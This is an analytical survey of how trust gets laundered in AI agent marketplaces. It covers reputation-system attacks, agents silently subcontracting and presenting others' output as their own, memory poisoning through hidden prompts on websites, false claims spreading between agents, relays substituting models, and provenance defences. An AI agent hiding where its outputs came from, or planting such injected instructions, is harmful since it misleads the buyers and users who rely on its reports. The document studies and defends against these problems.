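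The filter depends on accurate information about subjects. In Seliuchenko's experiments, 612 of the 682 links had no readable content, so TrustFlow estimated their subjects by averaging the two agents' profiles. If agents write their own profiles, U could write one that resembles R's. Seliuchenko acknowledges that TrustFlow doesn't handle dealings designed to distort this estimate. An attacker could also choose a closely related subject, much as Xia and Wang's attacker used note-taking jobs to win phone tasks.

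### Did TrustFlow resist laundering?

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 simulated agents in eight fields, such as medicine and finance. Ten search queries returned five agents each. Without an attack, 39 of the 50 results were agents in the right field, a precision of 78%. In the laundering test, a malicious agent made many calls to a clean intermediary, which called a well-connected agent. Precision stayed at 78%, and Seliuchenko calls TrustFlow "structurally resistant" to laundering.

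The test doesn't support this conclusion, because the malicious agent called the intermediary. Trust flows from the caller to the agent it calls, so the malicious agent gave trust instead of receiving it. To launder its reputation, it would need the intermediary to call it. In the four-agent example, the test is equivalent to D praising C, which doesn't raise D's trust under EigenTrust either.

Precision also can't measure what a launderer gains, because an agent counts as a correct result if it works in the right field, whether or not it is honest. A fraudulent finance agent at the top of a finance search would count as correct. This might explain why precision rose to 80% when five finance agents formed a ring and called one another heavily. When two medical agents attacked others in their own field, precision fell to 74%. Out of 50 places, these changes amount to one more correct result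 in the first case and two fewer in the second.

A more informative test would have the intermediary call a malicious agent in its own field, and would report that agent's rank before and after. Seliuchenko reports that two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50 despite making 148 calls with hidden content, but agents in this system don't gain trust by making calls.

Independent tests would be especially useful because Seliuchenko works at Robutler, which has a commercial interest in the method. Robutler (2025) describes its product as infrastructure for discovery, trust and payments between agents. The company has applied for patents on trust ranking, according to Tech.eu's *Robutler raises 400k from ZAS Ventures to build the YouTube of software* (2026).

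### Making endorsers share the loss

Wu and Konstantinidis propose a model called RepuLink, which charges endorsers when the agents they endorsed do badly. It records endorsements separately from ratings of work, and calculates every endorser's penalty as

π = γE(1 − g) + γ²E²(1 − g) + γ³E³(1 − g) + …

E is the table of endorsement shares, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the penalty at each step away from the offender. For agent j, g = e^(−βN), where N is the total negative feedback j has received and β sets how quickly g falls as N grows. As N increases, 1 − g rises from 0 towards 1.

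Suppose complaints have raised U's value of 1 − g to 0.8, and γ is 0.5. If U accounts for half of R's endorsements, R's penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. An agent that gave R half of its endorsements has a penalty of 0.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.05. RepuLink subtracts these penalties from the endorsers' reputations and adds rewards that it calculates the same way from positive feedback.

In a simulation with seven agents, three did equally good work, with a 60% chance of a positive rating on each job. One endorsed a good agent and ended with a reputation of about 0.87, one endorsed a bad agent and ended with about 0.60, and the third endorsed nobody. The results show that the mechanism works when endorsers don't try to get around it. *RepuLink* (2026) describes a working tool that applies the model, but Wu and Konstantinidis leave its resistance to attack for future work.

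One weakness of the formula is that it uses the amount of feedback instead of the rate of success. Suppose each job adds one point of feedback and both sensitivities are 0.01. An agent with 9,500 good jobs and 500 bad ones produces a reward signal of 1.000 and a penalty signal of 0.993. An agent with 500 good jobs and 9,500 bad ones produces a reward signal of 0.993 and a penalty signal of 1.000. R would gain or lose almost nothing by endorsing either. Basing both signals on the agent's success rate would fix this.

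Liability also discourages honest endorsements, which newcomers need most. And it gives rivals a new way to attack R, by hiring an agent that R has endorsed and filing false complaints.

### Capping what an endorser can pass on

EigenTrust already caps the trust C can pass on at 85% of C's own score, but this allowance never runs out, however badly D behaves. AgentValve instead treats trust as a stock that bad endorsements deplete.

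Suppose the buyer's link to R has a capacity of $10 and R's link to U has a capacity of $4. The buyer pays U $4 by this route, receives invented prices and complains. AgentValve permanently removes $4 of capacity from each link. R can now carry only $6 of the buyer's payments, including payments for R's own reports. If R vouches for one bad agent after another, the buyer can lose at most $10 through R, as long as the buyer complains each time and doesn't add capacity by rating new purchases from R positively.

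The idea predates AI agents. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from Bazaar, a system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces. They note that similar systems have limited unwanted messages and the influence of false votes.

False complaints are again the main drawback. In tests on the Ethereum graph with paths of up to eight links, Zhang and colleagues found that malicious buyers could destroy an average of $3.60 of capacity between honest agents for every $1 they paid to honest agents.

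### Discounting endorsements from the same owner

TrustFlow gives less weight to links between agents that appear to share an owner, based on evidence such as a common wallet or access key. This can work before anyone has complained, unlike a penalty. Seliuchenko doesn't test the reduced weighting separately.

A discount on links between agents with the same owner can fail if the system applies it before converting links into shares. Suppose C and D have the same owner, and the system first cuts the weight of C's link to D to a tenth. If C trusts A and D equally, D's share falls from a half to one eleventh, and its EigenTrust score falls from 0.089 to 0.017. But if C trusts only D, the conversion restores D's share to 100%, and D still scores 0.163. Applying the discount after the conversion, and returning the remainder to the pre-trusted agents, would fix this.

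An owner can still avoid the discount by using separate wallets and companies, and it doesn't apply if R is independent and U pays for the endorsement. The discount also penalises honest owners, who may know more than anyone else about how well their agents work.

### Trusting work and judgement separately

All these repairs still rely on the assumption that makes endorsement laundering possible. EigenTrust assumes that a good supplier is also an honest rater, and Anduin's bound assumes that the sellers a buyer already pays are honest. A buyer could instead keep two records for R, one for its reports and one for how the agents it recommended performed.

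Suppose R has recommended four agents, and one did well and three did badly. R now says U is good, with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. U's expected score is 0.92 if the buyer discounts this opinion by its belief in R's reports (190/202 = 0.941), but 0.58 if the buyer uses its belief in R's recommendations (1/6 = 0.167).

Donato and colleagues tested a version of this separation against malicious spies. They calculated a peer's "badness" from complaints about its files, giving more weight to complaints from peers with high EigenTrust scores. A peer's "dishonesty" was the sum of the badness of the peers it had rated. Spies had no badness because their files were genuine, but their dishonesty was high. When the system used both measures to choose which peers to trust, only 2–3% of downloads were fake, even when 70% of peers were malicious. With EigenTrust alone, up to 60% were fake. Honest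 peers supplied bad files by mistake 2% of the time, so the separation removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

The method was less effective when the malicious peers stopped rating dishonestly, and up to 13% of downloads were fake. Donato and colleagues also had to tune the thresholds so that they wrongly penalised fewer than 3% of honest peers. They didn't test what would happen if spies used their high scores to file false complaints against honest peers.

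Adding up badness also penalises agents that rate many others. If a typical honest agent has a badness of 0.01 and a fraudulent one has 0.5, an agent that vouches for 50 honest agents looks as dishonest as one that vouches for a single fraud. Averaging would correct this but make it easier to hide a bad endorsement, because an agent that vouched for 49 honest agents and one fraud would average only 0.02.

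R could also build a good record as a recommender by praising agents that everybody already trusts. Twenty such recommendations would give it a Beta score of 0.95 without showing that it can judge a newcomer. A stricter system would count only recommendations of agents that had little or no record at the time. Few agents are likely to have made many such recommendations, so most endorsers would start with no record as recommenders. Their praise would leave U's score at 0.5.

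## How does a trusted agent launder the output of an untrusted one?

An endorsement from R at least mentions U, so a careful buyer can discount it. With output laundering, the buyer never has to form an opinion of U, because U's prices arrive inside R's report. It takes four steps:

1. U sends lithium prices to R. U may attach a caveat, for instance that it estimated some of the days.
2. R works the prices into its report and leaves out the caveat and U's name.
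3. R delivers the report under its own name.
4. The buyer looks up R, sees 190 good reports out of 200, and relies on the prices as if that record covered them.

As after a hidden change of model, R's record is genuine but describes work done in a different way.

Tomašev and colleagues treat it as normal for an agent to pass parts of a task to others, which may delegate again. An intermediary can also justify the buyer's trust by checking the work. If R compares U's prices with a second source and throws out the bad ones, R may be right to put its name on the report. Delegation does harm when the buyer relies on the work more than it would if it knew who had made and checked it.

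Agents can easily hide this difference under current protocols. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes "opaque execution" as the key design choice in A2A, meaning that one agent gets another's result without seeing how it was made. This lets companies keep their methods private, but it also prevents the buyer from seeing step 2.

### Four ways to lose the origin

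| Form | What happens to U's prices | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed subcontracting | R gives U part or all of the job and delivers the result | A report by R |
| Summary or citation | R condenses U's file, or another agent cites R's report as the source | A firm statement with a good reference |
| Tool output | R calls a reputable data tool, which gets its prices from U | A result from a reputable tool |
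| Shared memory | Another agent saves U's prices in notes that R later reads | A fact that R seems to know already |

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives an invented but plausible example of subcontracting. An agent preparing a contract review finds another agent in a registry and hires it to summarise the indemnification clauses. The second agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up which party indemnifies which. The first agent adds the summary to its document, and nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake.

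A summary can leave out how uncertain a claim was, as well as who made it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent may narrowly prefer one of two figures and pass on only that one, which the next agent can't distinguish from a confident choice. In their experiments, models were less overconfident when they also received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty. Summaries can also drop restrictions. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), an auditing model found lost information in 28.3% of 120 handoffs where a summary left an unresolved approval to the next agent, and in none of the 120 that passed on the restriction directly.

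Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) explain in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that tools are a particular risk because agent software usually records whatever a tool returns as an observation. Another language model's output therefore gets the same standing as a sensor reading if a tool returns it. They would sort tools by what they do and never accept a language model's output as an observation.

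Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and their way of sorting evidence fits the lithium example badly. They class a database query such as U's price feed as an observation, though the prices may be invented. They require an observation to be confirmed before it counts as strong evidence, but U's prices are hard to confirm. R's reports would always count as weak evidence because R runs on a language model, even after 190 good ones.

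An agent's memory can mix up sources long after the original task. The agent may condense web pages, emails and tool results into notes for later use. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how such a note can turn something from a web page into the user's own preference or a confirmed procedure. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) attributes this problem to storing memories as plain text, which obscures where each note came from and how much authority it has. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) lists "manufactured corroboration" as another laundering channel, in which an agent mistakes several untrusted items for independent confirmation. The buyer that heard K's opinion of U from both R and S made the same mistake.

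Some companies already try to exploit AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reported that some "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites hid instructions telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. It found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't measure how often an assistant stored the claim or a user acted on it.

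### Honest intermediaries

R might know that U's prices are poor, might believe they are good, or might have dropped U's name to save space. In each case, the buyer overrates the prices. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but a market that punishes only deceit would leave much of the problem in place.

Ordinary software launders claims without anyone intending it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that, with no attacker present, summarisers dropped a claim's "unverified" status in 10–13% of outputs, and models that compress memory dropped it in 36–90%, depending on the model.

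The same thing happened to lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025). A lawyer used AI tools to generate an outline for a brief and sent it to a second law firm on the same side, which put the material into the brief. According to the lawyers' sworn statements, the second firm didn't know AI had produced the outline, and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

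About 9 of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions it cited didn't exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that the brief left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" until he looked up the decisions. He added that the false material almost ended up in a judicial order.

The second firm's ignorance explains only the first filing. After Wilner asked about two citations, the firm removed them and refiled the brief without mentioning AI, and the new version contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner concluded that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was tantamount to bad faith. He didn't state in the order how much the firms' standing contributed to his first impression. The error came to light because court decisions, unlike U's prices, are public, and a reader can look them up for almost nothing.

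### What happens to R's score

Suppose R starts sending 30% of its jobs to U. R is right 95% of the time on its own work, and U is right 60% of the time. The share of good reports that R delivers becomes

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845

After 100 more jobs, R's cumulative score is

(190 + 84.5) / 300 = 0.915

A buyer who relies on that score expects 8.5 failures in the next 100 reports and gets 15.5. U causes 12 of them, but all 15.5 go on R's record, and U still has no record. The error is largest for reports that contain U's work, where the buyer expects more than nine in ten to be good but only six in ten are.

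R's long good record delays the warning. On average, the cumulative score takes 182 jobs to fall below 0.9, and about 28 of those jobs fail. The score would take about 4,000 jobs to fall to 0.85.

Counting only recent jobs shortens the delay. The table compares three scores, each the plain share of good jobs. The last two columns give the chance that the score is below 0.9 after 100 more jobs.

| Jobs that count | Jobs until the average score falls below 0.9 | Chance of a score below 0.9 if R uses U | Chance if R does all its own work |
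|---|---|---|---|
| All | 182 | 9% | About 0% |
| Last 50 | 24 | 81% | 4% |
| Last 10 | 5 | 47% | 9% |

A window of 50 jobs catches most of the decline and rarely gives a false alarm when R is honest. A window of ten reacts faster but is too noisy, since two ordinary mistakes push the score below 0.9. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor involves the same trade-off. With λ at 0.9, a single honest failure lowers R's Beta score from 0.875 to 0.796, which is almost as low as the score would be if R kept using U, when it would settle around 0.788.

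These figures assume that buyers notice every failure. If they notice only half of U's errors, R appears to deliver 90.5% good reports, and its cumulative score after 100 jobs is 0.935. A falling score also doesn't show that U is the cause. R can drop U and recover its score, while U sells the same prices to another intermediary.

Rare but expensive failures barely affect any of these scores. Suppose R sends U only 5% of its jobs, and U is right 80% of the time. 94.25% of R's reports are now good, and after 100 jobs its cumulative score has fallen from 0.95 to 0.9475. If one of R's own mistakes costs the buyer $20, but a false price from U leads to a bad purchase that costs $5,000, the buyer's expected loss per report rises from $1 to about $51.

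There is a 37% chance that 100 jobs will pass without any of these expensive failures. Weighting ratings by the price of the job doesn't help, because the buyer pays the same for a report whether or not it contains U's prices. Counting only recent jobs can make matters worse, because a score based on the last 50 jobs no longer includes the $5,000 loss after 50 more jobs.

### Can a buyer detect the substitution directly?

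The best evidence comes from services called relays, which resell access to language models, often at a discount. A customer asks a relay for a particular model and gets back an answer, but can't see which model wrote it. The borrowed reputation here belongs to the advertised model instead of the intermediary, but the customer has the same problem as R's customers. Unlike them, it can send the same questions to the official service and compare the answers.

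*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. It tested three of them, with eight models each. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the pattern of answers matched a different model from the one advertised. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

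Chance errors are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried their matching method on six services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged only 3% of honest ones. But they stress that a mismatch doesn't prove which model answered or that the reseller meant to deceive anyone, and their results contain two reasons for caution:

- All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct model, so something other than a swapped model may have caused the collapse in medical accuracy.
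- Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A cheat would have little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for.

The study shows that readers of the 187 papers can't be sure which model produced the results, not that any of those results are wrong.

In a newer study of more services, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others gave answers that differed from the official service's for at least one model, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for seven of them, so passing one test is weak evidence that a relay will still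 match the official service a month later.

Wu and colleagues also simulated relays that replaced only some of the answers, as R does when it sends 30% of its jobs to U. The table shows the share of simulations in which their test detected a difference from GPT-6 Astra.

| Model that supplied the substitute answers | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% |
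| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% |

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose their questions partly by whether the same substitutes got them wrong. Even so, the test mostly missed GPT-6 Luna at 25%. Missing a substitute that gives nearly the same answers does less harm on questions like those in the test, but the buyer is still exposed if the two models differ on rare questions that the test leaves out.

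R's customers would find such a test much harder to run, because they have no official version of R to compare against and R could do its own work whenever it suspected a test.

### False information through a trusted tool

An agent could decide how far to believe a claim based on the channel it came through, instead of testing the output. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this on a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. Each new report has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If the fact has two possible values, a report in favour of one multiplies that value's odds by r / (1 − r).

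In the simulation, four trusted reports first establish the true value. An attacker then adds between 1 and 50 false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2, such as a web page. Singh ran 400 trials for each combination and counted how often the memory ended up with the false value.

| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest report | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
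| Goes with the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trusts confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caps trust at the channel's level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Confident wording is a poor guide to reliability because the attacker chooses the words. Singh's own system rated false claims written in an authoritative style at an average reliability of 0.96. The cap works because the attacker can't change the channel's level by rewording the claim.

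However, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when the same false reports arrived through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data, because the memory assigned them the tool's high trust level. When the reports kept the trust level of their original source, the success rate returned to 0%.

The formula explains both results. At a level of 0.2, each false report multiplies the odds of the false value by 0.25, so many such reports lower the probability the memory assigns to it. If a trusted tool has a level of 0.9, each report multiplies the odds by 9, and five laundered reports outweigh four genuine ones. At 0.5 a report has no effect, which fits Singh's finding that the protection holds up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. Under the same updating rule, the break-even level is 1 divided by the number of possible values, so with six possible values even reports at 0.2 would count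 in favour of the false one.

The final 0% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand and did not build the taint tracking that would carry them through the tool. In the simulation, restoring a laundered report's original trust level made it an untrusted report again, so the result had to match the earlier one. The experiment shows that source-based trust fails without taint tracking, but not that anyone can make the tracking work.

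The cap also makes the memory discount true reports in the same way as false ones, so when a truthful source sent corrections through a channel with a level of 0.3, the memory's accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%.

### How a false claim spreads from agent to agent

A false claim can also gain credibility through conversation. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026), a study led by the German research centre CISPA, had six networked agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent, the attacker, received a random wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. The researchers used questions that the honest agents got right when no attacker was present, and measured the attack's success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

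Success depended heavily on the attacker's position. Averaged over six language models, it was

- 0.65 when the attacker was the hub of a star, the one agent that all the others talked to;
- 0.33 when every agent talked to every other;
- 0.24 when the attacker was at the edge of a star and could reach the others only through an honest hub.

Only the last figure bears on laundering. The hub is one of five honest agents, so misleading it every time would give the attacker a success rate of only 0.20. Unless the rest of the measured rate is random variation between runs, some agents that never heard from the attacker must also have been misled, after hearing the claim from an honest hub that had come to believe it.

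Abedini and colleagues explain the pattern with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence one another. In each round, an agent's new belief is

γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs]

Here γ measures how firmly the agent holds to its initial belief, and α how slowly it changes its current one. Once beliefs settle, an honest agent's belief is a mixture of its initial belief and its neighbours' beliefs, with a weight ψ on the neighbours. An attacker at the hub of N agents who never changes its mind then contributes

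1/N + ψ × (N − 1)/N

of the group's average belief. With six agents and ψ at 0.5, that is 0.58. If each agent gives its neighbours equal weight, the corresponding formulas give 0.31 for a fully connected network and 0.23 for an attacker at the edge. These shares measure something different from the success rates, but they fall in the same order.

The hub formula has no term for how much the agents trust the attacker relative to other neighbours, because the attacker is their only neighbour. The lithium buyer is in a similar position if it learns about prices only from R. Adding more agents around the hub doesn't help much. As N grows, the hub's share approaches ψ, while the attacker's share in the other two networks approaches 0 if agents weight all their neighbours equally.

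The researchers then gave each agent a trust score and told the others to rely on it. The system's owner set the scores from ten warm-up questions with known answers. The attack's average success across five models fell from 0.22 without scores to 0.07 with them. But when the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly, success rose to 0.73, because the other agents followed its good score and nobody updated it. When the owner kept updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions, success fell to 0.22, the same as without scores.

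Continued updating worked because the owner scored each agent's first answer, before that agent had heard from anyone else. Each mistake then counted against the agent that made it. A market that rates only the finished reports records U's mistakes as R's, however often it updates R's score.

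## How can an output keep the trust level of its source?

Buyers overrate U's prices because R's report does not show that they came from U. Provenance defences attach the origin, or at least its trust level, to the data, so that U's low trust level stays with the prices when R reports them to the buyer.

### The least trusted input sets the limit

The simplest such rule is that a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input. It goes back to Kenneth Biba's 1977 report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, which ranks programs and data by how trustworthy they are. In the strict version of Biba's model, a program may not read data that ranks below it or write to data that ranks above it, so R could never use U's file. A looser version lets R read the file but lowers R to U's level from then on.

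Giving an output the trust level of its least trusted input sets an upper limit on its label but doesn't estimate how reliable it is. Suppose a report is right only if all ten of its inputs are right, and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The report is then right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The rule can also be too strict. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time. A practical system therefore also needs a way to raise a label.

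Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, applies the rule to agents that hire other agents. Auditors test how well each agent obeys constraints, resists fabricated claims and responds to ethical pressure. Each test yields a tier, and the agent's overall tier is the lowest of the three. The tier of a delegation chain is the lowest tier of any agent in it:

chain tier = min(tier of A₁, tier of A₂, …, tier of Aₘ)

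Suppose agent R scores 4, 5 and 4 on its tests, agent S scores 3, 4 and 5, and agent U scores 5, 1 and 3. Their lowest scores put them in tiers 4, 3 and 1. For a job that requires tier 3, R can work alone or delegate to S. If S passes the job on to U, the chain drops to tier 1 and loses permission to do the job, even though U scored 5 on one test. R is also liable for violations by the agents it hires.

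Baxi's proof establishes that no job can have a higher tier than the weakest agent on its recorded path. Baxi states the result more broadly, saying that a cartel can't use delegation to rise above the tier of its weakest member. That version counts every member, even on jobs that bypass the weakest one, and it assumes that every route through the cartel is a delegation chain to which the rule applies. R could avoid the rule by buying U's file as ordinary data and reporting no delegation, which would leave a chain of one agent at tier 4. Baxi's design also admits only tasks that a program can verify, so it excludes most research reports.

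### Labels that travel with the data

Taint tracking applies the same rule to data, so it can cover U's file even if R doesn't call the purchase delegation. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that works in three steps:

1. **Label data at entry.** The software around the language model labels each item according to where it came from. The user's request is trusted, while a public web page is not.
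2. **Carry the label forward.** When the model reads several items, its output gets the lowest trust level among them. In *SPA* (2026), a similar system, a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted.
3. **Check before acting.** Before a consequential action, such as a payment, a separate program compares the labels with a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes policies that always permit actions without serious consequences.

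Under such a policy, the buyer's agent could show its user a report that contains U's prices, but it couldn't place a large lithium order based on them.

Labels also have to outlast a single session. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches them to entries in the agent's memory, so a note based on an outside source keeps its low trust level after the agent summarises it. It also protects the labels cryptographically, because an attacker with access to the memory could otherwise change them.

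With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in data that an agent reads. FIDES also keeps untrusted data from lowering the trust level of everything else by storing that data in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading. If the main model needs information from the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as a number. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1.

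A fixed format keeps out hidden instructions but not false facts, since an invented lithium price is still a valid number. Success on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of protection against U.

### Why language models blur the trail

A language model's output may depend on everything the model has read, whereas in an ordinary program an analyst can trace which variables went into a sum. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, a system can only give the output the combined labels of all its inputs.

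Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, identify three kinds of influence that are hard to trace:

- The agent paraphrases its source, so no exact wording survives.
- The source changes a decision without appearing in the result. U's prices might lead R to recommend waiting a month, in a report that contains no prices.
- The agent stores information in one session and uses it in another.

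The NeuroTaint system looks for similar meanings as well as shared wording, and records where stored notes came from. If it finds no shared content, it replaces the suspect source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow of untrusted data. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while a FIDES-style system found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The gap may be exaggerated, because the FIDES-style system flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests that it didn't work properly with them. In the other 16, it found 108 of 160 flows.

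NeuroTaint examines an agent's logs after the event, so it can help assign blame but can't stop a purchase. It also needs the agent's intermediate reasoning, which R is unlikely to share with customers.

*GIF* (2026) instead estimates how strongly each passage influences an output by slightly altering the model's numerical representation of that passage. This could let R's own analysis stay trusted while conclusions that depend on U's prices get a lower trust label. Someone would have to set a threshold below which influence is ignored, and an attacker could try to stay just under it.

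### Lineage graphs

A lineage graph follows individual claims from agent to agent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first measured how far a single false claim can spread. They built teams of agents with six popular frameworks and gave the first agent in each team an outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even though some of those teams included a reviewer.

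In teams with a central coordinator, the claim spread to more agents when it started with the coordinator than when it started with a worker. In LangGraph, it reached 100% of agents from the coordinator and 9.7% from a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

Xie and colleagues model the probability s(i) that agent i relies on the claim. After each round it becomes

(1 − δ) × s(i) + (1 − s(i)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s(j))]

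The product runs over every agent j whose messages i reads. β is the probability that one such message persuades i, and δ is the probability that i drops the claim. For teams where all agents talk to each other, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent with three convinced colleagues then has a 1 − 0.63³ = 75% chance of adopting the claim in one round, but a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it later. The colleagues may all have got the claim from one source, in which case the agent makes the same mistake as the buyer that counted K's experience several times.

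The claim also spread more easily when it appeared to come from an authority. In tests with an outside attacker, a false claim with no such backing rarely affected the final result, but one presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator succeeded in 85–100% of tests in five of the six frameworks.

The defence intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims and compares them with a graph of confirmed claims:

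- If a confirmed claim implies the new one, the new claim passes.
- If a confirmed claim contradicts it, the message goes back to the sender with the evidence.
- Otherwise, the system either checks the claim or passes it on with an "uncertain" tag. A tagged claim can't help to confirm others.

The table compares three settings with agents that simply review their own messages.

| Setting | Uncertain claims it checks | Runs whose result was free of the false claim | Tokens per safe result | Time per safe result |
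|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review, no graph | None | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Speed | None | 89% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | Those from influential agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | All | 94% | 57,610 | 218 s |

Results were weaker than these averages for some kinds of false claims. In LangGraph, the Speed setting kept out only 58% of false claims presented as company policy, and no setting kept out more than 77% of those presented as urgent security fixes.

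Labels also did little unless the system acted on them. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but turned off blocking, 3% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2% with no defence.

The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. The lithium buyer has no comparable knowledge base for U's prices, so those prices would stay "uncertain" in every report that used them.

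### Who handled it, and is it true?

A company's own software can label data inside the company. But R and the buyer belong to different companies, so the buyer has to rely on labels that R supplies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that controls between organisations depend on shared infrastructure, such as standards for agent identity.

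One option is a signed delegation record, in which each agent signs a statement of who hired it, what it received and what it passed on. Each statement includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so a statement altered later would no longer match its fingerprint. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They also warn that a log may show which agent called a data service but not who hired that agent, which breaks the chain of responsibility.

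Signatures prevent later changes to a record, but R can still sign a record that leaves out U. Public payments offer a partial check. A buyer that knows R's x402 wallet could see that R pays U, but not which reports use U's data.

A record can also state the basis for an agent's claimed quality. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposes labels that show whether the claim rests on the agent's own word, its past performance, a certifier's attestation or an outside benchmark. Each result would also record which agents handled it and whether a tool, another agent or a person verified it.

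Prakash simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Three of them overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. A smaller test used three versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the highest claim came from the weakest.

| How the buyer chose | Average quality in the simulation | Average score with real models, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-claimed quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
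| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

Buyers who relied on agents' claims about themselves did worse than buyers who chose at random in 10 of 36 simulated settings, mostly when at least 30% of agents lied and their exaggerations were large. Prakash calls this the provenance paradox, because buyers with information about quality chose worse than buyers with none.

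The case for attestation is weaker than the table suggests. In the simulation, "attested" means that the buyer knows each agent's true quality, so 0.95 shows what a perfect certifier could achieve. Prakash didn't build a certification service. In the test with real models, which had only ten tasks, choosing by attestation did no better than choosing at random. An attestation can also be accurate but irrelevant. For example, a certificate for U's currency conversions wouldn't show whether its lithium prices are right.

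Proof of who handled an output is different from proof that it is true:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| U's signature on the price file | U supplied exactly this file | Whether the prices are right |
| A signed chain from U to R to the buyer | These agents admit to handling the data | Whether R used other suppliers |
| An attested quality score for U | U did well on somebody's tests | Whether this file is as good |
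| An independent source with the same prices | The matching prices are probably right | The prices nobody compared |

### What labels cost

**True information gets lost.** A label describes where a statement came from, so favouring trusted sources also suppresses true statements from untrusted ones. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured this on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. Adding 360 plainly worded false memories, about 1.2% of the total, reduced accuracy on 120 questions from 85% to 30%. A filter that catches most hidden instructions rejected none of these memories.

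Aegis ranks memories mainly by the sum

w_s × similarity to the question + w_t × trust

Memories from the user's own conversations have a trust score of 0.7, and memories from untrusted sources have a score of 0. Other things being equal, an untrusted memory outranks one from the user only if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity.

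| Weights | Lead in similarity that an untrusted memory needs | Accuracy with false memories added | Accuracy when the true evidence is untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ignored | 0 | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| w_t = 0.15, w_s = 0.60 | 0.175 | 31.7% | Not tested |
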